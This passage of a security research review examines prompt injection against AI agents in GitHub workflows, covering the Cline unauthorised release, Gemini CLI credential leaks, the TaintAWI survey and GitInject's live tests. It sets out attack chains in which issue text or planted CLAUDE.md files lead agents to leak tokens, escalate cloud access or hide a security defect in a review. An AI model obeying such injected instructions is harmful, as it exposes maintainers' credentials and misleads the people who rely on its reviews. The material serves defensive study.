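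Lisichkin ran the whole chain in copies of the two workflows inside Pillar's own organisation, after relaxing the triage agent's system prompt. He argues that a system prompt is not a reliable security boundary and says he wanted to show what follows a successful injection. That is a reasonable purpose, but the test provides little evidence of how easily an outsider could have manipulated the agent on gemini-cli. The draco leak is better evidence, because a live Google workflow followed instructions injected through an issue. Pillar found the same workflow in at least eight other Google repositories.

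Google published an advisory on April 24, eight days after the first report. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reproduces it with the maximum severity score of 10. The advisory covers two faults in Gemini CLI itself. When a project was set to approve every tool call automatically, the program ignored any detailed limits on shell commands, so a setting intended to allow one harmless command allowed all of them. Lisichkin's research concerned this fault. Elad Meged of Novee Security found the other, which is related to config-file injection. In automated runs, the program trusted configuration files in its working folder without asking for confirmation.

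The score therefore applies to a widely used tool, not to the route through the test workflow. Fixing the tool also didn't fully close that route in other projects. Lisichkin warns that an agent can still find a token the job has saved to disk if the project's permitted commands include one that reads files.

### From the runner to a cloud project

In August 2026, Pillar Security published a third Lisichkin investigation, in which the second hop was outside GitHub. The gemini-cli workflow connected to Google Cloud through Workload Identity Federation, which lets the cloud provider accept a workflow's identity and issue temporary credentials, so projects don't have to store a permanent key. But while the job was running, the runner held a plaintext file that could be used to sign in.

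An outsider could use a malicious issue to make the agent run commands, read that file and sign in as the workflow's service account. That account could impersonate other service accounts, and through them Lisichkin gained the Editor role, which gives broad power to change a cloud project's resources. The attack needed only one agent and one workflow. GitHub's rules about triggers and job tokens would not have affected it, because the later steps all took place in Google's cloud.

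Google later told Pillar that the project was a sandbox used only for Gemini CLI's triage automation, so the direct damage would probably have been limited. The excessive permission is more worrying because it came from Google's official component for running Gemini CLI in workflows, whose documentation directed users to a setup script. Other users who followed the instructions may have created the same permission in cloud projects with more valuable resources, although Pillar's demonstration on one project does not show how many did.

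### A poisoned cache and an unauthorised release

The Cline case is the only one of these that ended in an unauthorised release. Cline is an open-source coding assistant, and on December 21, 2025 its maintainers added a Claude agent to triage new issues. In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan explains how an attacker could have used an issue's title to steal the project's publishing credentials.

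Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent, which had a shell and could write files. Its prompt included the issue's title. Khan found that a title could get the agent to install a package from an outsider's copy of the repository. Packages can run code during installation, so the outsider's code would run before the model could inspect it. Khan says this worked in every attempt in his replica of the repository, but he does not give the number of attempts.

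The triage job could read the code and write to issues, and the only secret directly exposed to it was the provider key. But it ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly builds. The triage job lacked the permission needed to overwrite existing cache entries. However, GitHub removed old entries as soon as the cache exceeded 10 GB, so a job could fill the cache to force out the genuine entries, then add altered ones under the same names.

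The nightly job would later restore those entries and run the outsider's code with access to the publishing credentials. Because the job ran on a schedule, the attacker did not have to trigger it, and no check on comments or authors would have applied. GitHub's June 2026 cache restriction now blocks this route by default.

Cline's production releases did not use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve them, but neither precaution protected against a stolen nightly credential. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a publishing token to the publisher, and the same publisher released both the nightly and production versions. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used one package for both versions of its command-line tool. Anyone with the nightly credentials could therefore publish a production release without going through the workflow that required approval.

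Khan reported the fault on January 1, 2026, tried to reach Cline several more times, and published his findings on February 9. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Saoud Rizwan, 2026) says the team removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. However, the team deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it used to check showed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked.

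The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have valid npm and marketplace credentials. He passed the warning to Cline, which replied on February 11 that it had revoked all the credentials. On February 17 someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool, and it remained the current version for about eight hours.

The release's only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline found no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions and no unauthorised changes to its source code. Rizwan describes the impact on users as low, which is fair given what the package did. But whoever held the token could have published malicious code to run on developers' machines. Rizwan accepts that giving such an agent a shell was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

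SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker obtained the token. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise says that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the triage agent and the cache. The Hacker News (2026), however, presents the chain Khan described as what happened. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done and says that a third party used the token, but doesn't describe any evidence of the theft itself.

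There is still good circumstantial evidence that the attacker used the route Khan described. Between January 31 and February 3, he saw failures in the nightly workflow that matched the traces of Cacheract, his public tool for demonstrating cache attacks. He inferred that someone had poisoned the cache, but he was not sure they had entered through the triage agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public proof of concept before he announced it, then used the triage agent to steal the secrets. If so, the test Khan ran to support his private report gave the attacker a working example before the fault was fixed.

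If Khan's explanation is correct, the privilege boundary failed between one agent, the triage agent, and an ordinary publishing job. The investigation's title lists three agents because it includes Cline and OpenClaw, but Cline was the product under attack and OpenClaw was the software that the altered package installed. Neither took instructions from the triage agent.

### Changes that an agent writes

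An outsider can also attack through the files an agent edits. Microsoft found an example in a fork of a major open-source documentation project, where an AI bot tried to resolve each new issue. The bot could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. Someone submitted what looked like a request for diagnostic telemetry, and the bot opened a pull request that added an invisible image tag carrying a malicious script to a documentation page.

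If anyone had merged the change, the published page could have sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft believes the person, who may have been a researcher, was using the fork to test attacks before disclosing or exploiting them. The case shows that someone outside Microsoft's lab was experimenting with these attacks, but it was not an attack on the main project. The remaining barrier was the decision to merge, which the bot could influence by presenting the change as a routine response to an issue.

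The same route is more dangerous when the file is a workflow, because a workflow determines what later jobs can do. Khan has separately reported a case in which GitHub's Copilot agent wrote the pipeline flaw. Once a maintainer merges a workflow with such a flaw, an outsider may be able to attack it by conventional means, without manipulating any model. Restricting who can talk to the agent would not help, because the agent's work is finished by then and the job that the outsider exploits may contain no AI.

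### What case reports cannot show

These reports cannot show how common the faults are. Researchers look for workflows that seem vulnerable and usually publish when an attack succeeds, so there is no count of the workflows they examined and found safe. Aikido's five companies and Pillar's eight additional repositories are minimum counts of those affected, not rates. Pillar's repositories also shared one Google template, so they are closer to one repeated design decision than to eight independent mistakes.

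The cases also overlap in the products they involve. Daelman's report, Guan's report and both Lisichkin investigations described here involve Gemini CLI or its workflow component, and most of the others involve Anthropic's tools. The four Gemini CLI reports are good evidence that its workflows had several separate weaknesses, but they provide much less evidence about agents from other companies.

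The reports contain even less information about how often attempts fail. Daelman writes that leaking a privileged token was "almost always possible" when a project let anyone start the Claude Code action, but he doesn't give the number of trials. Lisichkin writes that the Gemini agent refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, but that his own request succeeded because it did not mention secrets. Microsoft's team found nothing in an hour of automated analysis and made progress only after giving its AI model the source code. These remarks suggest that attempts often fail while researchers are searching for an attack, even if the finished attack works reliably.

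Some successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Khan saw the suspicious failures at Cline because he kept checking its public logs, and few repositories have an outside researcher doing that. An attacker who used a stolen token only to read private data might leave no trace as visible as an unauthorised release.

Commercial interests affect which cases receive attention. Aikido, Pillar, Microsoft and SafeDep all sell security products, and Lisichkin's report on gemini-cli ends by advertising Pillar's scanner for agents in pipelines. Cline, by contrast, has an incentive to make the damage look small. Google, Anthropic, GitHub and Cline each acknowledged faults or changed their products, so the central technical findings do not rest on the sellers' word alone. Estimates of how widespread the problem is have much less independent support.

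The table compares the cases. "Demonstrated" means that researchers carried out the attack themselves.

| Case | What the outsider controlled | What acted first | What carried influence further | What the attack reached | Exploited or demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd | Issue title and body | Gemini triage agent | No second hop shown | Provider key and job token | Demonstrated in a private copy with test credentials |
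| Comment and Control, Claude | Pull request title | Claude review agent | No second hop shown | Provider key and job token | Demonstrated in a test repository |
| Comment and Control, Gemini | Issue title and comments | Gemini agent | No second hop shown | Provider key | Demonstrated |
| Comment and Control, Copilot | Hidden text in an issue | Copilot agent, after a user assigned the issue | No second hop shown | Four credentials | Demonstrated |
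| Claude Code action | Text in an issue or comment | Claude agent | No second hop shown | Provider key | Demonstrated in a lab |
| google/draco | Issue text | Gemini triage agent | No second hop shown | Provider key and cloud sign-in credentials | Demonstrated on the live repository |
| gemini-cli dispatch | Issue text | Gemini triage agent | Stolen job token, used to start an ordinary test job | Token with write access to the code | Demonstrated in copies, with a relaxed system prompt |
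| Cloud federation | Issue text | Gemini triage agent | Credential file, then impersonation of service accounts | Editor access to a cloud project | Demonstrated on a Google sandbox project |
| Cline | Issue title | Claude triage agent, on the likely account | Poisoned cache, restored by an ordinary publishing job | npm publishing token and an unauthorised release | Exploited, with the method of theft unconfirmed |
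| Documentation fork | Issue text | AI issue-resolving bot | Pull request that the bot wrote | Proposed change containing a malicious script | Attempted by an unknown person in a fork |

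## A survey of deployed agent workflows

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues described TaintAWI, a program that reads workflow files and looks for a path from an outsider's text, through a language model, to an action the workflow can take. They ran it on 13,392 deployed workflows they had collected, reviewed the results by hand, and confirmed faults in 496 workflows across 440 repositories.

Most of those 496 workflows appear to use a language model without tools rather than an agent. The survey's method was also poorly suited to finding the kind of call that connected the agents in google/adk-python. The survey is more useful as a count of the first step, where an outsider's text enters the workflow.

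### Two patterns of injection

Wang and colleagues use the term "agentic workflow injection" for a fault in which a workflow puts text controlled by an outsider into a model's prompt, or into something else the model reads, and that text then influences what happens under the workflow's authority.

In the prompt-to-agent pattern, the text affects how an agent uses its tools. In the prompt-to-script pattern, it affects a later script through the model's answer, so the model doesn't need tools because the script can make changes.

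Wang and colleagues assume the attacker is an outsider or a contributor with few permissions. They exclude faults in an action's own code and older pipeline attacks such as cache poisoning. Their definition therefore covers Cline's triage agent, but not the poisoned cache that probably carried the attack further.

### Few actions control who can start them

Before looking at workflows, the researchers studied the actions that maintainers build them from. They took 1,035 candidates, mostly from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace, and found usable metadata for 1,033. A language model classified each action from its documentation and code. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the records and agreed with 95.9% of the entries.

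Of the 1,033 actions, 160 run an agent, 572 call a model without giving it tools, and 301 do not use a language model. Maintainers can configure the prompt in 453 of them, and 371 pass the model's answer to later steps. Only 21 let maintainers control which callers can start the model.

The 2% figure understates the share of workflows with such a control available, because it includes the 301 actions with no model to protect and weights unused and popular actions equally. Among the ten most used actions, only Anthropic's claude-code-action and OpenAI's codex-action have such a control, but they account for 5,704 of the 7,858 workflow references to those ten. (The survey's text gives the total as 7,258, but its itemised figures add up to 7,858.) Most workflows built on popular actions therefore have a control available, although maintainers can set it to admit everyone.

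### How TaintAWI traces a stranger's text

TaintAWI uses taint analysis, which marks untrusted data at its source and follows it to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation. The researchers first had to define three sets:

- **Sources** are fields an outsider can fill in, such as an issue's title and body, a comment, a branch name or a commit message.
- **Sinks** are the places where the text can do harm. They include an agent's prompt and any later command that changes labels, edits a pull request or pushes code.
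- **Guards** are controls on who can start the model. Some are settings in the action, and others are conditions in the workflow, such as an author-association check or a maintainer's approval.

An instruction telling the model to ignore prompt injection does not count as a guard, because the model reads it alongside the hostile text.

The program converts each workflow file into a structured record of its triggers, jobs and steps, then builds a dependency graph, *G* = (*V*, *E*cf, *E*df, *α*), from that record. The nodes *V* are values and steps. The edges *E*cf show the order in which things can run, *E*df show where data can flow, and *α* holds details such as which action a step calls. The program then uses the specifications from the earlier study to mark each action's prompt inputs and model outputs.

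Taint spreads through this graph according to five rules. In the table below, *τ*(*v*) = ⊤ means node *v* is tainted, and *u* ⇝ *v* means data can flow from *u* to *v*. The last column shows how each rule works in the simplified issue-labelling workflow from openai/codex, in which one job gets labels from the agent and another applies them.

| Rule | Formal statement | In the Codex workflow |
|---|---|---|
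| 1. Source | If *u* is a source, then *τ*(*u*) = ⊤ | The new issue's title and body become tainted |
| 2. Data flow | If *τ*(*u*) = ⊤ and *u* ⇝ *v*, then *τ*(*v*) = ⊤ | The workflow copies both fields into the prompt, which becomes tainted |
| 3. Prompt-to-agent | If *τ*(*u*) = ⊤ and *u* is a prompt input of an agent, report a fault | The prompt belongs to codex-action, which runs an agent, so the program finds a prompt-to-agent path |
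| 4. Model output | If *τ*(*u*) = ⊤ and *u* is a prompt input of action *A*, then *τ*(*v*) = ⊤ for every model output *v* of *A* | The agent's final message becomes tainted |
| 5. Prompt-to-script | If *τ*(*v*) = ⊤, *v* is a model output, *v* ⇝ *w* and *w* is a script sink, report a fault | The message becomes a job output, then a variable, then the argument of the labelling command, so the program finds a prompt-to-script path |

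TaintAWI then checks whether an outsider can reach the paths it has found. In the Codex workflow, the setting that controls who may start the agent allows anyone. The second job's condition checks only that the first job was not skipped. Neither stops an outsider, so TaintAWI reports both patterns.

The model-output rule treats every output as tainted whenever the prompt is, which overestimates the danger by design. Ordinary taint analysis follows copies of data, but a stranger's words can change the label a model outputs without being repeated. When the researchers disabled the rule, the program found only 103 of the 496 confirmed cases. The guards they list all control who can start the model and none checks its output, so the rules could still flag a workflow that accepts only labels from a fixed list.

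The labelling script in this example can only add labels to the issue, so an outsider who controlled it would gain little unless a label triggered something else. The agent's sandbox and tools determine what it could do before giving its answer.

### What "confirmed exploitable" means

TaintAWI flagged 519 workflows. The researchers judged 496 to be exploitable and 23 to be false alarms, a precision of 95.6%. Of the 496 exploitable workflows, 153 had already been reported by others but remained unfixed, and 343 were previously unknown.

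"Exploitable" here means that a reviewer read the workflow and agreed that an outsider could reach the sink under the threat model, not that anyone ran the workflow and made the model misbehave. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some paths may be hard to exploit because of repository policies, missing secrets or workflows that fail at runtime.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) tests attacks by running live agents in temporary repositories. The same team's essay, *We cannot simulate AI security research*, argues that most of the survey's attacks would probably fail in practice. An attacker must start the workflow, get text into the model's context, deceive the model, and then reach something valuable. The essay adds that reading files can also miss real attacks, such as those that use a token an earlier step saved to disk.

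The criticism of what the survey tested is fair, but the conclusion that most of the attacks would fail is a prediction, since the essay does not describe running the 496 cases. TaintAWI at least partly addresses the first two obstacles by checking guards and tracing text into the prompt. The survey provides no evidence on whether the models would comply, which probably depends on the request. Getting a model to choose the wrong label may be much easier than getting it to reveal a credential.

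Maintainers' responses provide some outside evidence. The researchers prioritised 187 of the 343 new cases, those in repositories with at least one star or a record of a successful workflow run. The other 156 presumably had neither, so many may never have been in real use. The researchers formally reported 85 of the 187. The other 102 were in repositories with no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities, so the researchers withheld the details and asked the maintainers to open one.

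The researchers had received 26 replies when they wrote the paper. Maintainers had accepted or fixed only 24 of the 187 cases, but they had received full reports on just 85. A fix shows that a maintainer thought the risk worth removing, but it does not show that the attack worked. OpenAI acknowledged the Codex case, but the survey does not list it among those accepted or fixed.

### How many cases the program missed

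Nobody has a complete list of vulnerable workflows, so the researchers could not measure recall, the share of real faults that the program finds. They estimated how many faults it missed by running four other tools on the same files. Two were scanners for prompt injection in workflows, and two were general taint analysers that the researchers adapted to recognise prompts as sinks.

The four tools raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts each, but none covered more than 78 of the 496 confirmed cases. From each tool, the researchers sampled 100 alerts that TaintAWI had not raised, and found 13 real faults among the 400. TaintAWI missed most of these because of gaps in its list of actions or its analysis of scripts.

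The four tools raised roughly 5,800 alerts that did not match a confirmed case, counting duplicates. Even at the low rate of 13 in 400, up to about 190 of these would be real faults, though the true number is probably lower because the tools' alerts must overlap.

The check is weakest for prompt-to-script faults, the most common pattern in the results. All four tools stop at the prompt and cannot trace a model's answer into a later script, so they could not have revealed many of the faults of this type that TaintAWI missed.

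### Most confirmed cases have no agent

The prompt-to-script pattern appears in 419 of the 496 cases and the prompt-to-agent pattern in 103, with 26 showing both. That leaves 393 cases with only the prompt-to-script pattern. The same number of cases use ai-inference, GitHub's action for sending a prompt to a model and returning its text, and the remaining 103 use other actions. These matching counts strongly suggest that only 103 of the survey's confirmed cases involve an agent with tools, although the survey does not draw this conclusion.

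Many of the other cases copied the same mistake from a GitHub template. The template asked a model to summarise each new issue and posted the summary as a comment. The older version inserted the model's answer directly into a shell command, so shell syntax in the answer could run as code. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but existing copies did not change. Of TaintAWI's 519 reports, 93 concerned workflows that had reused the old version.

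Of the confirmed cases, 429 started with an outsider's issue and only 24 with the text of a comment or review. The path led to an operation that changed something on GitHub in 391 cases and to a shell or another tool in 307; some led to both. Only four involved sending data over the network, although an attacker may not need to do so if the workflow can post a comment.

The rates for individual actions are more informative than the total. Each rate in the table is the number of confirmed cases for an action divided by the number of surveyed workflows that use it.

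| Action | Built-in caller control | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| codex-action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| claude-code-base-action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| ai-inference (no tools) | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The first and third rows are the most useful to compare because Anthropic makes both actions and both run the same agent. The action without a caller control has a rate about 35 times higher. This fits the researchers' view that actions should have safe defaults, since few maintainers add protection themselves. TaintAWI found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach a sink if nobody restricted access. Settings in the action blocked 335 of them, while conditions in the workflow blocked only 56, 29 of which also had protective settings in the action.

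The comparison is observational, and maintainers may choose the two actions for different jobs. TaintAWI may also miss text that an agent fetches, because it traces only fields that the workflow file copies from the event record. Wang and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the issue's number and letting it retrieve the text with a restricted command. Their count would probably omit a workflow that followed this advice, even though the stranger's words would still reach the model. López and Vandevanter's *Agentic Actions Auditor*, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, lists fetching text this way as an attack route.

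### How well the sample represents current workflows

The survey did not collect every workflow, even for the actions it covered. It found 5,212 workflows using claude-code-action, while Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports more than 12,000 public workflows using it. Different search dates and the survey's exclusion of forks may explain part of the gap.

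Maintainers are also moving away from workflow files that name a published action, which is the method the survey searched for. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) traced the history of agent workflows in 6,345 repositories. Among newly added agent workflows, the share using a dedicated action fell from 73.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. More maintainers now run an agent's command-line program directly or use GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that turns a written task description into a workflow file. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li et al., 2026) found 25,014 GitHub Agentic Workflows, nearly twice the survey's whole collection, although that count includes forks.

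Ogenrwot and colleagues also report more reassuring figures on access control. In their data, 85% of agent workflows that respond to issues or comments restrict who can start them, compared with guards on 41% of the 881 workflows in the survey. They caution that their labels are not definitive security assessments. The two groups also differ. The survey's group contains only workflows with a path from an outsider's text to a sink, and many of them use ai-inference, while Ogenrwot and colleagues studied named coding agents in active repositories with at least 300 commits. Careless access control may therefore be concentrated in small projects and plain-model workflows. Even in the more established repositories, though, only 55% of the 327 agent workflows using `pull_request_target` restricted who could start them.

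### What the count means for calls between agents

TaintAWI clears a workflow if an author-association check blocks outsiders. This is correct when an outsider posts the comment directly, but not when the outsider can get another agent to post it from an account that the check admits, such as adk-bot's. Lists of approved bots and tests for write access inside an action can fail in the same way, because they also depend on the account. Rejecting bots might not help either, since adk-bot was an ordinary user account.

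TaintAWI detected 362 workflows in the survey and then cleared them because they had guards. If a manipulated agent can get past those guards, up to 362 workflows were wrongly cleared. The true number is probably much smaller, since each repository would also need a public-facing agent that posts with a personal or App token and can produce the event that starts the guarded workflow.

Checks on the caller's identity can also fail without a second agent. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,174 hijackable workflows among 112,568 on GitHub. Its threat model includes cases in which an outsider plants text for the agent to read and an authorised person then starts the agent. Checking the caller's identity does not stop this attack, although the survey treats that check as a complete defence. This total is not directly comparable with the survey's, because the two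 studies selected workflows differently and used different tests.

TaintAWI is also limited by its dependency graph. It builds one graph per workflow and follows data between steps, between jobs, and into reusable workflows that the first one calls by name. Wang and colleagues describe no edge from one workflow's comment to another workflow that responds to comments. Their rules also do not distinguish a comment posted with the job token, which cannot start another workflow, from one posted with a personal access token, which can. The same applies to labels. If a label from the Codex workflow started another agent, TaintAWI would report the labelling fault but not the second agent.

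A search for published actions would probably also have missed the workflows for the ADK chains' public-facing agents, because those agents ran from the repository's own code. Even if the collection had included those workflow files, the graph would not have connected the two agents, and the second would have passed the author check.

The program can find some agent-to-agent calls. When one agent's answer passes through a job output into another agent's prompt in the same workflow, the model-output rule propagates the taint and the prompt-to-agent rule reports the second agent. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of their cases have this form. Direct delegation inside a harness is harder to detect because it may leave no trace in the workflow file. In one run log that Khelifi and colleagues collected, a review agent started three background reviewers and combined the findings of the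 two that responded.

It is therefore reasonable to infer that the survey undercounts agent-to-agent calls, but this is not one of its findings, and the size of the undercount is unknown. It may be small, since powerful agents that write code seem to be uncommon in pipelines. Ogenrwot and colleagues classified only 5.7% of agent workflows as implementing changes, compared with 38.4% for review and 34.4% for triage.

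A better count would require analysing all of a repository's workflows together, along with the accounts its agents use. Workflow files alone would not be enough, because they usually name the secret that holds a token but not the account the token belongs to or what that account can do.

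## Live experiments in real pipelines

The survey did not establish whether a model would obey a stranger's text or what the agent could then reach on the runner. GitInject, an open-source framework from researchers at Virginia Tech and the company AI Sequrity, tests both by attacking real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories. The researchers published their results in June 2026 and later revised them.

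The main finding of *GitInject* concerns config-file injection. Several models that refused an instruction in a pull request's description followed the same instruction when it arrived in a project file that the harness loads as guidance from the project's owner. The paper's evidence covers how an outsider gains control of a first agent and which settings limit the damage, but it includes no test in which one agent starts another.

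### How the framework runs an attack

For each run, GitInject creates a public repository and adds the workflow under test, some source code and the secrets the workflow needs. It then places the attack text in a pull request, issue or comment. GitHub starts the workflow as it would for any project, so the credentials, sandbox and network limits are real. When the run ends, GitInject records the outcome and deletes the repository.

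The framework checks the repository after most attacks to determine whether they succeeded, for example whether a credential appears in a comment. Attacks on a reviewer's judgement need a different test because they succeed when the review fails to mention a defect. A Gemini model assessed those reviews, and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

The study covers eleven named attacks. Six use configuration files to target Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's tools, and for each provider, one attack steals credentials and the other manipulates a review. Four put instructions in the text of a pull request or issue, and the last makes the agent produce very long answers that the project pays for. The fourth provider in the study is Cline, whose agent ran on OpenAI models in these tests.

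The researchers tried the attacks in 23 combinations of attack and workflow, with five runs for each model, and confirmed 15. They counted a combination as confirmed if any model tried in it complied, so the total is little evidence of how the strongest models behave. For example, OpenAI's reviewer leaked its job token in response to a pull request description only when it ran on gpt-4o-mini, and the same attack failed every time with gpt-5 and gpt-5.4.

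### How a contributed file becomes the owner's instructions

Coding agents need information about a project's conventions, such as how to run its tests. Maintainers usually put this in a file with a name the harness recognises: `CLAUDE.md` for Anthropic's tool, `AGENTS.md` for OpenAI's and `GEMINI.md` for Google's. The harness loads the file before the agent starts its task and gives it more authority than the text of a pull request.

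A review workflow often fetches the project as it would look after the proposed merge. If the pull request adds or changes one of these files, the harness loads the outsider's version when it starts. The agent then reviews the pull request under rules the outsider wrote, and the model's context doesn't show that maintainers have yet to accept them.

The researchers used this route to make agents publish credentials in review comments and to hide a defect. In one test, a pull request added a module to protect web forms from forged requests, but the time the module took to compare secret values leaked information. The accompanying `CLAUDE.md` contained a claim that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and an instruction not to report them. Claude complied, describing the comparisons as appropriately handled and raising only minor issues. In a run without the file, Claude reported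 the defect.

An owner could have good reasons to tell an agent to leave some checks to another team. Because this is ordinary project guidance, it is hard for a model to recognise as an attack, unlike a request to publish a credential, which looks suspicious wherever it appears.

### The same instruction by two routes

The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. The text attacks include pull requests and issues, except for OpenAI's models, whose reviewer handles only pull requests. The table excludes the attack that runs up costs.

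| Model | Attacks in pull request or issue text | Attacks in configuration files |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-opus-4-7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

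The researchers compared delivering the same payload through a pull request's description and through a configuration file, with the model and workflow held fixed. The seven models that followed configuration files gave 14 such comparisons. In ten of them, the attack worked only through the file. It worked through both routes in the other four, which were the two attacks on gpt-4o-mini and the manipulated review on each of the two Flash models. Only claude-opus-4-7 and gpt-5.4 resisted both routes.

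The ten pairs are good evidence that the harness's treatment of a file affects the outcome, since nothing else about the attack changed. The two resistant models show that the choice of model also matters. They are the newest Claude and GPT models in the comparison, but gemini-3.1-pro-preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed the instructions in both files. With two attacks per model, the results don't establish that newer models will resist this kind of attack.

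In every set of five runs on GitHub, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, but five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and five successes with one as low as 56.6%. An outsider who can open several pull requests might succeed even if the rate is low.

To check whether the results depended on exact wording, the researchers also had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks for each route. They ran every paraphrase once on claude-sonnet-4-5. All the configuration-file versions worked, and all the pull request versions failed. This makes it less likely that the original results were due to the particular wording, at least for the model tested.

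### GitLab and Hugging Face

Config-file injection needs only a workflow that fetches an outsider's file and a harness that trusts it, so it is not limited to GitHub. The researchers adapted two of the Claude attacks to GitLab, another code-hosting service, and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

| Attack and route | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated review, configuration file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
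| Manipulated review, pull request text | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Stolen token, configuration file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Stolen token, pull request text | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

On Hugging Face, the token theft worked just as reliably through the pull request's text. The researchers suggest that the agent there may give this text the same authority as the owner's instructions, but they did not inspect the agent's context to confirm this. If they are right, an outsider would not need a configuration file to gain that authority.

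The researchers wrote both non-GitHub workflows themselves and did not test GitLab's own AI product. The results show that the attack can work on other platforms, but not how many real projects on those platforms are exposed.

### Barriers an outsider would still face

GitInject assumes the attacker is a stranger working from a fork, but GitHub's defaults would stop some of these attacks before the model read anything. The Claude and Codex reviewers ran on the `pull_request` trigger. According to Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions*, this trigger gives a run from a fork no secrets and only a read-only job token. Without secrets, the agent would normally lack the key to its model, and with a read-only token it could not post a stolen credential.

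By default, the Anthropic and OpenAI actions also accept only callers with write access, according to Wiz. The results for these two reviewers therefore apply most directly to contributors who can push a branch to the project itself, and to projects that have relaxed the defaults.

Google's published Gemini workflow uses `pull_request` too. The researchers changed it to `pull_request_target`, an option Google documents with a security warning, so that runs started from a fork would have access to secrets. Newer protections may now block that version of the attack. GitHub added a safeguard to its standard component for fetching code that refuses to fetch a fork's code under this trigger, and scheduled it to reach all supported major versions on July 16, 2026. Projects remain exposed if they opt out, pin an older release or fetch the code another way.

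None of these barriers helps when a maintainer asks an agent to look at a stranger's pull request. Fendley and colleagues included this gap in caller checks in their threat model. In this case, the run has access to the project's secrets, and the harness may still load files from the stranger's branch.

OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* describes this route for a related file in Anthropic's action. A pull request could include a configuration file defining MCP servers, which are programs that supply an agent with tools, and the action enabled all of them. This let an outsider run code on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets once a privileged user or an automatic trigger started the agent. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.74 by restoring the affected files from the pull request's target branch before the agent starts.

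By late April 2026, Anthropic had extended the protection to the `CLAUDE.md` in a project's top folder. In *fix*, a proposed change to the action, mahangu (2026) pointed out that the harness also loads `CLAUDE.md` files from subfolders, which the protection did not yet cover. It is unclear whether GitInject's results for Claude apply to releases that restore the top-level file. Anthropic warns in its security documentation that its lower-level action, claude-code-base-action, does not restore these files.

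### Why simulated tests missed working attacks

Most tests of prompt injection use simulated tools, which are cheaper and safer than live systems. To see what such tests would miss in a pipeline, the researchers adapted ten attack tasks to three existing benchmarks. AgentDojo places agents in simulated applications, InjecAgent tests injections against agents with tools, and ToolEmu uses a language model to imitate tool responses.

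The researchers combined the ten tasks with five models and two jobs (reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed build). They kept the 69 combinations, or attack channels, that all three benchmarks could represent and that had a matching live result. Attacks worked in live runs on 14 of these channels. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14 (71.4%), and the other two benchmarks missed all 14.

The main reason is runner state, meaning the files, credentials and settings on the machine when the agent starts. Six of the ten tasks depended on it. For example, an injected instruction might tell an agent to find the job token that an earlier step saved. In a simulation, the agent may obey but find nothing because no earlier step ran, and the benchmark records a failed attack. On a real runner, the same agent finds a working token.

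Runner state can also change while the model and the workflow's purpose stay the same. Version 6 of GitHub's standard component for fetching code moved the saved token from the repository's Git settings to a temporary folder, according to *ci*, a proposed update to the Git project's workflows (Schindelin, 2026). An attack that checks only one of those places could succeed on one version and fail on the other.

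Real infrastructure can also stop attacks that look successful in a simulation. Two of the ten tasks involved reading a token from the agent's environment or sending data to an outside server. On the real runners, the sandbox had removed the token and the network rules blocked the connection.

The 71.4% figure is not a general failure rate for simulators, because the researchers chose the tasks and none of the three benchmarks was designed to reproduce a build runner. With only 14 successful attacks, the 95% interval for AgentDojo's miss rate, calculated with the researchers' method, runs from about 45% to 88%.

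The revision also changed the underlying data more than the percentage suggests. The original version reported 80 successful live attacks among 100 combinations, of which AgentDojo missed 57, or about 71%. If the revision started from the same 100 combinations, as its description suggests, removing 31 would have left at least 49 successes. It reports only 14, so the researchers must also have changed many of the live verdicts. The revision also withdraws a claim that a pull request description had made Google's agent leak its job token. The explanation based on runner state is still convincing because it follows from how the simulated tools work, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

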